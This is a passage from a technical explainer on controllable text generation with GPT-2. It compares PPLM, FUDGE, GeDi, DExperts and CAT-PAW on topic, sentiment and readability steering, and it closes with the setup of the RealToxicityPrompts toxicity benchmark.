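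The results for single topics show where the methods differ:

| Topic | Unsteered | Steering only | Steering and reranking | CTRL | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 4% | 19% | 27% | – | 33% |
| Religion | 5% | 57% | 54% | 100% | 28% |
| Politics | 20% | 72% | 69% | 50% | 35% |
| Science | 24% | 49% | 62% | 40% | 40% |
| Legal | 7% | 29% | 41% | 25% | 63% |
| Space | 7% | 5% (?) | 45% | – | 10% |
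| Computers | 8% | 6% (?) | 64% | 35% | 40% |

The two figures with question marks, published as 4.7% and 5.8%, don't fit the reported average of 46.9%. They are probably 47% and 58% with misplaced decimal points, which would make the average 47.3%. The perplexities for weighted decoding are also inconsistent. The topic averages range from 38 to 51, with a mean of 42, so the 32.1 in the main table is probably too low, and weighted decoding probably had no real advantage on this measure.

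Weighted decoding scored higher on the legal and military topics and failed on space. This is probably because the legal list contains words such as "case", "law" and "evidence", which fit easily after an opening like "This essay discusses". The space list has only 18 words, including "galaxy" and "asteroid", which are so improbable after a neutral opening that multiplying their probability by 11 rarely brings them into the top five. PPLM reached 45% on space because it can keep changing the internal state until such words become plausible.

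### The test on sentiment

For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the word list with the classifier. They generated 45 positive and 45 negative texts with each version, using 15 openings such as "The chicken" and "The year is 1910". They also evaluated the texts with a second classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews. The comparison included a GPT-2 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive text.

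| Method | Right sentiment (people) | Right sentiment (classifier) | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 3.65 |
| Gradient steering only | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 2.79 |
| Steering and reranking | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
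| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 37.4 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 3.54 |
| Steering and reranking, rated against CTRL | 70.0% | – | – | – | – | – | 3.36 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (positive only) | 13.3% | 77.8% | 217.3 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 3.31 |
| Steering and reranking, rated against fine-tuned GPT-2 | 84.4% | – | – | – | – | – | 3.68 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% | 31.7 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 3.67 |
| Steering and reranking, rated against weighted decoding | 61.1% | – | – | – | – | – | 3.75 |

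People found the intended sentiment in 19% of the unsteered texts, while the classifier, which had to assign a sentiment even to neutral texts, detected it in 52%. The classifier's 96.6% for CTRL may also be too high, because CTRL's sentiment codes prompt it to write product reviews with a high or low rating, and the classifier was trained on reviews.

The fine-tuned model's 13.3% is half of the 26.7% in the detailed results, as if its missing negative texts had been counted as failures. PPLM was far ahead of it on either figure. CTRL and PPLM were nearly level, since CTRL's 76.7% is 23 texts out of 30 and PPLM's 70.0% is 21.

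Reranking mattered much more here than for topics. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to sentiment being common in unsteered text, so that a batch of ten is likely to contain a suitable candidate. The selection was also stricter, because the software kept only the best text of each ten. The detailed results, which include a third classifier for clickbait, show how much depended on it:

| Style | Unsteered | Reranking only | Steering only | Steering and reranking |
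|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Negative | 35% | 55% | 38% | 73% |
| Clickbait | 36% | 49% | 33% | 61% |

For negative text and clickbait, gradient steering alone had almost no effect and lowered fluency by 0.6 to 0.8 points. It helped only when the software could choose among ten steered texts, possibly because the steps made the texts more varied in sentiment without changing the typical text much.

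Weighted decoding also used the classifier here, to estimate the correction given by Bayes' rule, but the result was no better than unsteered text, probably because the estimate was poor. The classifier averages over the whole text, so one more token hardly changes its output, and every candidate's probability is multiplied by nearly the same factor. For sentiment, PPLM sets γ = 1, which divides the gradient by its length, so even a small gradient produces a full-sized step.

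These results don't show whether a word list or a classifier steers better, because no attribute was tested with both. The lists were tested on seven topics and the classifiers on sentiment, clickbait and toxicity. The openings, number of updates, step size and strictness of the reranking also differed, so the gap between 74% for sentiment and 52% for topics may not be due to the classifier.

### How one word crowds out the rest

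The published samples include continuations of "The potato" generated with the science list at increasing step sizes. At 0.01 the text cites researchers from Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it discusses electrons and chemical bonds. At 0.05 it starts repeating the word "experiment" after one sentence, and at 0.1 it contains little else. Other samples got stuck on "experiment" or "science" at 0.03, so the step size that causes repetition varies. Dathathri and colleagues found that stopping the updates after 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition.

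*PPLM Revisited* (2022), a study on the blog of ICLR, the conference that had published PPLM, tested the method with a list of 50 machine-learning terms. PPLM favoured "feature" and "dataset", the terms on the list that are most common in general English. The researchers then tried a list of the four words "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance". With no opening text to set a subject, most of the output was about sport.

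This follows from the word-list score. Write S for the summed probability of the listed words. If the software could adjust the logits directly, the gradient of log S would push them as follows:

- a listed word with probability pᵢ: up by (pᵢ / S) × (1 − S)
- an unlisted word with probability pⱼ: down by pⱼ

Each update raises the logits of the listed words in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose "sport" has a probability of 1% and the other three words 0.01% each. "Sport" then accounts for 97% of S, and an update that adds 2 to its logit adds only 0.02 to each of the others. This widens the gap between "sport" and the other words, whereas a constant logit bias would preserve their relative probabilities. Since the next update starts from the new probabilities, the gap keeps growing.

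PPLM's actual updates change keys and values instead of logits, so the probabilities of words that GPT-2 represents similarly tend to change together, and the calculated shares are only approximate. The calculation also helps explain the potato texts. Once "experiment" has appeared a few times, GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, which gives it a larger share of the next update.

The repair is to give each word a weight vᵢ:

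log p(a | x) = log Σ vᵢ × p(wᵢ)

A listed word's share of the upward push is now vᵢpᵢ divided by the weighted sum. In the example, a weight of 100 on each of the three rare words makes all four shares equal. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number adds a constant to the score and leaves the gradient unchanged.

ICLR Blog Track reports that samples were closer to technical subjects than to sport when the rarer words had higher weights, though some were still poor. The evidence is a handful of texts that the researchers read themselves. Fixed weights, like a constant bias, can't adapt to the context.

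The original lists have the same weakness. The legal list contains everyday words such as "will", "state" and "order", and the military list contains "leave", "major" and "general". In one legal sample, a city "will be officially recognizing" a lake under a new name, and apart from an attorney's title the text has almost nothing to do with law. The full system scored lowest on these two topics. Everyday words can't fully explain the low scores, because the computer list includes "home", "key" and "process" and scored much higher.

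Words with several meanings also cause problems. When PPLM steered a text about a pizza restaurant towards outer space, the model wrote that there was room for "two additional space spaces". In another sample, about a chicken, the model went on to describe starfish as "the stars that inhabit the inner solar system". The word list contains "star", which is probably also the first token of "starfish", so the score rises before the model has completed the word.

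### When the opening and the list don't match

Dathathri and colleagues also tried openings unrelated to the topic. They needed two to three times the usual step size, and they judged the results fluent and sensible. *PPLM Revisited* used one of these combinations, "The potato" with the military list, as its reproduction test.

Two of the three texts stored in the original demonstration notebook contained military words but made little sense. When the researchers ran the same code with the same settings, only one of three texts had a military word, and that text read more like cooking. They then raised the step size and the KL penalty, as the original instructions advise, and all three texts contained military words, but without any real connection to potatoes. The code from the original repository gave similar results, and its texts had far fewer military words than the published example.

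Three texts per setting are too few to establish a failure rate, and this combination is harder than the neutral openings in the main test. The demonstration also depends on its settings. In the README published with their code, Dathathri and colleagues run this same example with a step size of 0.03 and a γgm of 0.99, compared with 0.01 and 0.9 in the main test.

To see how the settings interact, ICLR Blog Track drew 400 random combinations of four of them: the step size, the KL penalty, γgm and the number of tokens over which the updates continue. For each combination, the software generated five 20-token texts for each of 31 pairs of opening and word list, or 62,000 texts in all. Higher values of all four settings went with lower perplexity. Lower values of γgm and the step size went with more distinct word sequences.

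The researchers interpret this as a conflict between fluency and variety. For the step size, the lower perplexity may instead come from repeated list words, which would make it a sign of worse text. The sweep didn't measure whether the texts were on topic, so it couldn't identify a best setting.

The researchers also compared the influence of the list with that of the opening text:

| Goal | Opening | Word list | Result |
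|---|---|---|---|
| Any question | None | Question words and "?" | No questions |
| Any question | "What" | "?" | Good questions, some without a question mark |
| Text on machine learning | None | 50 machine-learning terms | Technical, but not about machine learning |
| Text on machine learning | A sentence about training a model | None | Mostly about machine learning |
| Question on machine learning | "How" | 50 machine-learning terms | General questions |
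| Question on machine learning | A sentence about training a model, then "How" | 50 machine-learning terms | Mostly good questions on machine learning |

The first row matches what See and colleagues found with weighted decoding, so changing the internal state instead of the logits didn't make question words a better proxy for questions. The later rows suggest that the opening text matters more than the list, which is also the conclusion in ICLR Blog Track. But the study had no run with "What" or "How" and an empty list, so we can't tell whether the list contributed anything once the opening was right. GPT-2 could only continue a text, so the researchers had to write an opening that implied the subject. Later chat models also accept a direct instruction.

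### Common words and reading difficulty

The last experiment in *PPLM Revisited* used word lists to steer a property of style, readability. Text should be easier to read if PPLM favours the most common English words. The researchers made lists of the 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 most common words in a large corpus of American English. They combined each list with 25 openings, from "The pizza" to "Convex optimization is". For each opening they generated five texts of up to 100 tokens and kept the one with the best PPLM score.

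| Word list | Words among the 1,000 most common | Perplexity | Flesch (higher is easier) | Gunning fog (lower is easier) | ARI (lower is easier) | Coleman–Liau (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 33.2 | 69.0 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 words | 79% | 23.8 | 70.8 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 words | 76% | 29.6 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 words | 76% | 26.0 | 70.1 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 6.7 |

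PPLM used more common words, and its texts contained fewer technical terms when the opening was on a difficult subject. The researchers saw no such trend for everyday subjects. The steered texts scored as slightly easier to read on two of the four readability formulas and as harder on the other two.

The four formulas disagree because they give different weights to sentence length and to the length or difficulty of words. The Automated Readability Index (ARI) gives sentence length a large weight, while Coleman–Liau depends mostly on letters per word. The 1,000-word list made the words simpler but had no way to shorten the sentences. The ARI and Coleman–Liau scores imply that the average word shrank from about 4.2 letters to 3.9, while the average sentence grew from about 23 words to 27. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over 25 texts, but they also fit the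 other two formulas.

The word lists contained only lower-case forms, so when the researchers raised the step size from 0.08 to 0.2, the model began its sentences with lower-case letters. Adding capitalised forms might have produced capitals in the middle of sentences instead.

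## FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts: steering with a model that judges the text

PPLM runs several backward passes through the language model for every token, and each update accounts for only the next token. Three other methods from 2020 and 2021 do not change the model's internal state. The language model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, a second model evaluates where each candidate would lead, and the software changes the probabilities accordingly. An ordinary classifier would need a lot of computation for this, because it would have to evaluate each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 candidate tokens separately at every step.

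### How each method scores the candidates

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) uses a small classifier that Yang and Klein train on unfinished text. They turn each labelled text into many training examples, one for every prefix, and give each prefix the label of the whole text. The classifier B therefore learns to forecast from a fragment how the finished text will turn out. During generation, the software appends each candidate x to the text so far, runs the classifier and computes

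new P(x) ∝ P(x | prefix) × B(a | prefix, x)

where ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. To save time, it considers only the 200 candidates with the highest probability under the language model. The classifier needs nothing from the language model except a shared set of tokens, so users can switch to a larger model without retraining it. They can also combine several attributes by adding up the log-probabilities from several classifiers, provided the attributes are roughly independent.

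GeDi (Generative Discriminator) avoids testing the candidates one by one. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, start from a class-conditional language model, which like CTRL learns to write different kinds of text after different control codes. Such a model can also work in reverse as a classifier. It gives the probability of a text under the code for the wanted attribute, c, and under the opposite code, c̄. If both kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

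P(c | text) = P(text | c) / [P(text | c) + P(text | c̄)]

One forward pass per code gives the probability of every possible next token, so two passes are enough to score the whole vocabulary. GeDi then multiplies each token's original probability by P(c | prefix, x)^ω, where the exponent ω sets the control strength.

In long texts, this class probability tends to reach almost exactly 0 or 1 for every candidate, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The software therefore takes the t-th root of both text probabilities, where t is the number of tokens so far. It also ranks the candidates by class probability and keeps only the smallest top-ranked group that holds a set share of the total probability (30% in the sentiment tests).

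DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DExperts*, doesn't compute a class probability at all. They fine-tune one language model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite attribute. With z for the original logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the new logits are

z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

This multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α. DExperts amounts to a logit bias that two models recompute for every token at every step. The software cuts off the tail of the original distribution before it adds the difference, so the experts can't restore a token to which the original model gave a low probability.

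| Method | Judging model | Training data | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Small recurrent classifier | For topics, 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Medium | Classifier scores 200 candidates |
| GeDi | GPT-2 Medium with control codes | IMDb film reviews for sentiment, AG News articles for topics | Two passes through the judging model |
| DExperts | Two fine-tuned GPT-2 models | For sentiment, about 4,000 film-review texts from SST-5 for each side | One pass through each of the two models |

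All three need much less computation than PPLM. In the version of *GeDi* published a year later, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) measured 0.095 seconds per token for GeDi with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), compared with 0.060 seconds without steering and 3.116 seconds for PPLM. FUDGE generated 420 texts of 80 tokens in at most 15 minutes, or under 0.03 seconds per token, while PPLM took a few hours. These two sets of figures come from different hardware and language models, so they don't show whether GeDi or FUDGE is faster. DExperts roughly triples the computation when its experts are as large as the original model, but much smaller experts steered nearly as well.

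GeDi and DExperts can also work through an API that returns enough next-token probabilities. In tests of both methods on GPT-3, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so the next token had to come from those 100.

### One step worked through

Krause and colleagues illustrate GeDi with the opening "The party was" and a class-conditional model trained on film reviews. The table uses their probabilities for the two codes. The GPT-2 column is invented, with the four words as the only candidates.

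| Next word | GPT-2 | Positive code | Negative code | Class probability | After multiplying by it | After DExperts with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| cinematic | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| okay | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Used on its own, the film-review model would give "cinematic" a high probability under either code. Comparing the codes cancels out this bias because the word is equally likely under both.

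With the same class probabilities, FUDGE would produce the same result as GeDi with ω = 1 and no root or filter. "Amazing" gains a factor of only 1.8 over "okay", because the class probability can at most double, from 0.5 to 1. DExperts uses the 9 to 1 ratio directly, and that ratio has no upper limit. The class probability also depends on the text so far, so FUDGE and an unmodified GeDi stop steering once the text is certain to be positive. DExperts keeps favouring positive words as long as its two models give them different probabilities.

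The settings used in practice are much stronger. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues set α to 3.2, which gives "amazing" an advantage of 9^3.2, or about 1,100, over "okay". Krause and colleagues set ω to 30, but the t-th root shrinks the effect of this exponent as the text grows. If the text so far is equally likely under both codes, the advantage of "amazing" over "okay" is about 1,200 at the fourth token and only 1.4 at the hundredth.

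The root doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, which the filter depends on, so the filter still removes "awful" at the hundredth token. In the sentiment tests, the filter was more effective than the weighting. At nearly equal perplexity, a classifier found the intended sentiment in 95% of texts with the filter alone, 86% with the weighting alone and 96% with both. But in the toxicity tests, the weighting alone worked better than the filter alone.

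### The same word lists with and without a forecast

Yang and Klein's topic experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison of lexical and discriminator-guided steering. They reused the word lists and openings from the PPLM tests, again with GPT-2 Medium. FUDGE and the constant logit bias used the same lists and sampled each token from the ten most likely.

However, FUDGE's classifier in this experiment uses the text so far to predict whether a given word from the list will appear in the rest of the text, not whether the text is on topic. Both methods therefore use the word list as a proxy for the topic, and the experiment mainly tests how much looking ahead helps.

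Requiring every word on a list to appear would be unreasonable, so Yang and Klein treat a text as on topic if it uses about four of them. For a list of N words, the number added to a candidate's logit is

(4 / N) × Σ log P(wⱼ appears later | prefix, x)

The space list shows how this differs from a constant bias. It has 18 words, so each forecast has a weight of 4/18. Suppose "asteroid" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. Writing it now makes its appearance certain, which multiplies its probability as the next word by 1,000^(4/18), or 4.6. "Telescope" isn't on the list, but if writing it would make each of the 18 words 1.5 times as likely to appear later, its probability as the next word is multiplied by 1.5^4, or 5.1. A constant bias of 4 would multiply the odds of "asteroid" by 55 and would not raise the probability of "telescope".

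The formula also avoids the problem that let "sport" crowd out the other words in PPLM. PPLM adds up the probabilities of the listed words, so the most common word dominates the sum. FUDGE adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, so doubling the probability of a rare word raises the sum as much as doubling the probability of a common one.

Yang and Klein measured success by counting how many different related words from outside the lists each text used. They excluded any related word that contained a listed word or was part of one, so most plurals of listed words did not count. Three people also judged each pair of texts.

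| Method | Related words per text | Grammaticality | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | On topic (people) | Fluency (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 37.1 | 0.78 | 16% | 4.11 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 24.9 | 0.70 | 24% | 3.95 |
| Constant bias of 4 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 33.8 | 0.42 | 49% | 2.50 |
| PPLM without reranking | 0.48 | 0.78 | 43.1 | 0.78 | 45% | 4.05 |
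| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 | 0.75 | 74–78% | 4.16–4.30 |

FUDGE has a range of human ratings because people compared it with each of the other methods separately. In the comparison with the constant bias, they judged 75% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and rated their fluency at 4.21. The forecast therefore made the same word lists far more effective, without the repetition.

The comparison between FUDGE and a constant bias depends heavily on the measure. When Yang and Klein tuned both methods on a list of fantasy words, they counted the listed words themselves. A constant bias of 4 produced 0.57 of them per text, about twice the 0.28 that FUDGE produced at the strength used in the main test.

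The constant bias might have done better with more tuning. Yang and Klein tried no value between 2, which was too weak, and 4. They also used the same value for all seven lists, although the lists differ in length and in how common their words are. FUDGE also had a classifier trained on 10 million texts from the model it was steering.

FUDGE's lead over PPLM is less certain. Yang and Klein scored the texts that Dathathri and colleagues had published, without tuning PPLM themselves, and the difference in related words was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human raters found a wider gap, judging 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. The original PPLM study reported a similar 47%, so the two groups of raters probably applied similar standards.

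Yang and Klein illustrate the forecast with a text about space, in which FUDGE generated the phrase "mysterious ship" before "Earth", a listed word. "Ship" was not on the list, but it made a later listed word more likely.

Looking ahead matters even more for rhyme. In another test, FUDGE had to complete the final couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Each second line had to have ten syllables in iambic metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE combined three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and sentence endings. A rule-based checker accepted 44% of its lines, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM or unsteered GPT-2. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE first wrote "pretty", so that "clear" could fall on the tenth syllable. A constant bias towards words that rhyme with "fear" would make them more likely at every position in the line. The drawback of FUDGE's control was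 that average perplexity rose from 44 to 71.

### Results for sentiment and news topics

The main test of GeDi was whether a model trained on film reviews could control the tone of other kinds of text. Krause and colleagues took the openings of 50 book chapters and had GPT-2 XL continue each one twice, once with a positive tone and once with a negative one. Annotators rated tone from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive) and fluency from 1 to 5, and a classifier checked the sentiment. The table shows the results with greedy decoding and a repetition penalty.

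| Method | Tone, aiming for positive | Fluency | Classifier agrees | Tone, aiming for negative | Fluency | Classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 3.73 | 4.43 | 96% | 2.15 | 4.06 | 96% |
| PPLM | 3.70 | 4.37 | 76% | 2.57 | 4.21 | 78% |
| GeDi's judging model, writing alone | 3.13 | 3.83 | 62% | 2.30 | 3.68 | 76% |
| CTRL | 2.85 | 3.99 | 48% | 2.87 | 4.07 | 48% |

Unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 3.16 for tone and 4.35 for fluency. People saw no difference between GeDi and PPLM when the aim was a positive tone, although the classifier scored GeDi 20 points higher. GeDi was clearly stronger for a negative tone. With top-p sampling, it was also stronger for both tones, but its negative texts had a perplexity of 26.7, about twice that of unsteered text.

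For topics, Krause and colleagues used four categories of news. Each training text had a topic word in front of it, and the judging model learned to tell whether the two matched. At generation time, the user therefore only has to supply a topic word, even one that was never a topic in training. To test this, the researchers trained four versions of the model, each with one category left out, and used a separate classifier to assign each generated text to one of the four categories.

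| Topic | Unsteered GPT-2 XL | GeDi, trained on the topic | GeDi, topic left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news | 22% | 72% | 30% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 62% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% |
| Science and technology | 68% | 83% | 84% |

A single word was enough to steer the text towards sports, but had much less effect for world news. The figures for science are hard to interpret, because the classifier had to choose one of the four categories and put most unsteered text under science. In the 2020 version of the study, people rated unsteered text at 1.97 out of 5 for relevance to science and technology, and text steered by GeDi at 3.45. For business, the rating rose from 1.95 to 4.41, while linguistic quality fell from 3.44 to 3.21 out of 4.

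Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on sentiment and toxicity, but not on topics. They took openings from web text and had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times. They used a classifier to sort the openings into neutral ones, which led to positive and negative text about equally often, and positive or negative ones, which almost always led to text of that sentiment. The hardest task was to continue a negative opening with positive text, or a positive opening with negative text. The table shows how often the classifier found the intended sentiment.

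| Method | Positive text, neutral opening | Positive text, negative opening | Perplexity | Negative text, neutral opening | Negative text, positive opening | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 50% | 0% | 29.3 | 50% | 1% | 29.3 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94% | 36% | 45.8 | 96% | 64% | 45.9 |
| DExperts, small experts | 95% | 32% | 42.1 | 96% | 55% | 39.9 |
| Expert writing alone | 80% | 44% | 64.3 | 76% | 38% | 65.1 |
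| Anti-expert only | 61% | 4% | 46.0 | 66% | 6% | 44.2 |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% | 58.4 | 91% | 60% | 84.1 |
| PPLM | 53% | 9% | 142.1 | 61% | 10% | 181.8 |
| CTRL | 62% | 19% | 43.8 | 62% | 21% | 35.9 |

DExperts had the best combination of control and perplexity. The version with only an anti-expert used the original model in place of the expert, and it almost never continued a negative opening with positive text. Steering away from negative text is evidently not the same as steering towards positive text. PPLM's average perplexities are high because of a few extreme texts, so they are a poor guide to its typical text.

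The classifier that scored sentiment was trained on SST-5, the same film reviews that Liu and colleagues used to train the experts. This may have favoured DExperts, but it can't explain the whole result. PPLM did poorly even though its classifier was also trained on SST-5, and GeDi got slightly worse when Liu and colleagues retrained it on those reviews. Human raters agreed with the general ranking. When the task was to turn a positive opening negative, they preferred DExperts to PPLM, CTRL, the unsteered model and a further fine-tuned model in 62% to 78% of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its texts were less fluent and less relevant to the opening.

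Neither study included a word list, so neither shows how far a constant bias could have controlled the same attributes.

### Why stronger control costs fluency

Discriminator-guided methods also lose fluency when the control is too strong, though usually less abruptly than a constant bias. When Yang and Klein doubled FUDGE's strength on the seven topics, the number of related words per text rose from 0.59 to 0.76, but perplexity rose from 40.7 to 56.5 and grammaticality fell from 0.79 to 0.74. In the tuning test on fantasy words, doubling the constant bias from 4 to 8 lowered grammaticality from 0.79 to 0.47.

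The exponent on the class probability causes the loss. Bayes' rule calls for an exponent of 1, and a higher one counts the same evidence several times. Suppose a sensible word has a probability of 10% and a class probability of 0.5, while a nonsensical word has a probability of 0.001% and a class probability of 0.9. With an exponent of 1, the sensible word is still more than 5,000 times as likely as the nonsensical one. With an exponent of 20, the nonsensical word is about 13 times as likely as the sensible one. Removing the tail of the distribution first, as DExperts does, prevents the most extreme cases, but it can't prevent a grammatical word from appearing in the wrong place.

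Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attribute most of the problem to such misplaced words. Steering applies at every position, including those where no word with the attribute would fit. In one of their examples, PPLM steers a text about the potato towards military subjects. After the words "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely continuations concern vegetables and crops. PPLM makes "war" the most likely instead, so the text describes the potato as one of the world's first war weapons.

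Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that changes the control strength λ at each position. Its simpler version uses a word list. The software adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the listed words and divides the sum by a threshold τ:

f = Σ P(wᵢ | prefix) / τ

It then steers with strength λ × f. If τ is 1%, steering drops to a tenth of its normal strength when the listed words have a combined probability of 0.1%, and rises to five times its normal strength when they have a combined probability of 5%. When the model is about to write "awful", for example, the next word is already going to be a judgement, so a positive word would probably fit. A second version replaces the list with a small trained network that estimates how relevant the next token will be to the attribute.

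Gu and colleagues added the regulator to four methods and had GPT-2 Medium write positive continuations of "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They varied the control strength and measured how quickly perplexity rose as a classifier rated the texts more positive. The table gives the rise in perplexity for each 10-percentage-point increase in positivity. It also gives the results at each method's best setting, without and with the word-list regulator.

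| Method | Perplexity cost | Cost with regulator | Positivity | Positivity with regulator | Fluency (people) | Fluency with regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 | 53% | 58% | 2.73 | 3.03 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 | 55% | 60% | 2.88 | 2.92 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 | 65% | 65% | 3.46 | 3.48 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 | 52% | 58% | 3.20 | 3.25 |

The regulator cut the measured loss in fluency by more than half for every method, but people noticed little improvement except with PPLM. The evidence is also limited to two openings and 100 texts per setting. Human ratings of positivity never averaged above 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the typical text was still close to neutral. The table also doesn't rank the four methods fairly, because FUDGE used PPLM's classifier instead of one trained on prefixes, and the number of candidate tokens ranged from 10 to 200.

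For topics, Gu and colleagues measured success by counting the listed words, which Yang and Klein had avoided in their main test. This measure suits the regulator particularly well, because the regulator steers hardest where listed words are already likely. On military topics, the regulator lowered FUDGE's average perplexity from 53.3 to 42.8, while the number of listed words barely changed. People judged 52% of the texts to be on topic, up from 50%, and rated their fluency 3.73, up from 3.57. Words with several meanings also caused errors. For example, "tank" and "company" are on the military list, so the regulator could strengthen the steering in a text about water storage or business.

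The word-list regulator generally did better than the trained one, which Gu and colleagues suspect had learned from noisy labels. The list helps determine when to steer, but the discriminator still determines which words to favour.

These figures describe GPT-2, but Shin and colleagues' 2025 tests on chat models showed the same trade-off.

### A discriminator is a proxy too

A discriminator learns whatever distinguishes the labelled texts in its training data, which may not be the attribute itself. One cause is that labelled texts usually come from a few narrow sources. Sentiment labels, for example, come mostly from reviews, so a model trained on them also learns how reviewers write.

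This is easiest to see when such a model writes on its own. In the book-chapter test, annotators thought 61% of the texts from GeDi's judging model resembled film reviews. One opening shows a woman called Tracy welcoming visitors to her office, and the judging model continued it as a review of a film with characters called Tracy and Jennifer, including the line-break codes from its training data. CTRL had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, and 27% of its texts resembled such reviews. Liu and colleagues found that their experts, when writing alone, tended to turn every text towards films.

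GeDi and DExperts counteract this by comparing two models, or two codes, from the same source. Whatever positive and negative reviews have in common cancels out, as with "cinematic" in the worked example. In the GeDi study, fewer than 5% of the steered texts resembled reviews.

The comparison can't cancel out words that are more common on one side. If dissatisfied reviewers mention the script more often than satisfied ones, "script" becomes a negative word in any text. In the 2020 tests, annotators thought 16% of GeDi's negative texts resembled film reviews, compared with 2% of its positive ones. These figures are for a version trained only to predict text. With an additional training objective that rewarded correct classification, 7% of the negative texts resembled reviews. A published negative continuation of the scene with Tracy still mentions "some bad horror movie script".

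*GRACE* (Wen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) looks for the same contrast in stored text. At each step, the system retrieves passages similar to the current one and separates those with the wanted attribute from those with the opposite one. It estimates next-word probabilities for each group and subtracts one set from the other. A word that is likely in both groups probably belongs to the source, and the subtraction removes it. As with GeDi, a source-specific word that is more common in one group remains.

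Discriminators can also pick up superficial features of a text. Yang and Klein used FUDGE to make translations from Spanish more formal. The average formality score from a separate evaluator rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the translations stayed as close to the human references as before. But many of the changes only corrected capitals or punctuation. For example, "that was what you had to do" became "That was what you had to do". Capital letters do go with formal writing, but a user who asks for a formal tone probably wants more than corrected capitals and punctuation.

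A text can also satisfy the discriminator but lose its meaning. In Gu and colleagues' test, PPLM continued "My dog died" with "when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" Liu and colleagues used DExperts to rewrite sentences in a more positive or negative style. In the negative version of a sentence about cats playing with yarn, the cats played with "rotten cereal". A review that praised the food but complained about rude staff became "A very nice restaurant".

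## Reducing toxic output by banning or penalising words

Toxicity seems well suited to a word list, because much abusive text contains recognisable swear words and slurs. The software only has to keep listed words out, so strong steering can't make the model repeat them, as it did with topic words. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested a ban on listed words and a learned set of logit biases alongside PPLM. Later studies of GeDi and DExperts used its collection of prompts.

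### The shared test

Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, is the prompt. The model continues it for up to 20 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic and about 77,000 are not.

The toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, an online service that the company Jigsaw built for comment sections. It defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Gehman and colleagues count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

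The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, which give two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic.

Both measures describe the worst case, not the typical text. If every continuation has the same probability q of being toxic, the toxicity probability for k continuations is

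1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 2.6% and k = 25, this is 48%, which matches GPT-2's actual result on non-toxic prompts. With k = 10, it would be 23%. The risk actually varies between prompts, but scores from different numbers of continuations still aren't directly comparable.

### A word filter and a learned penalty

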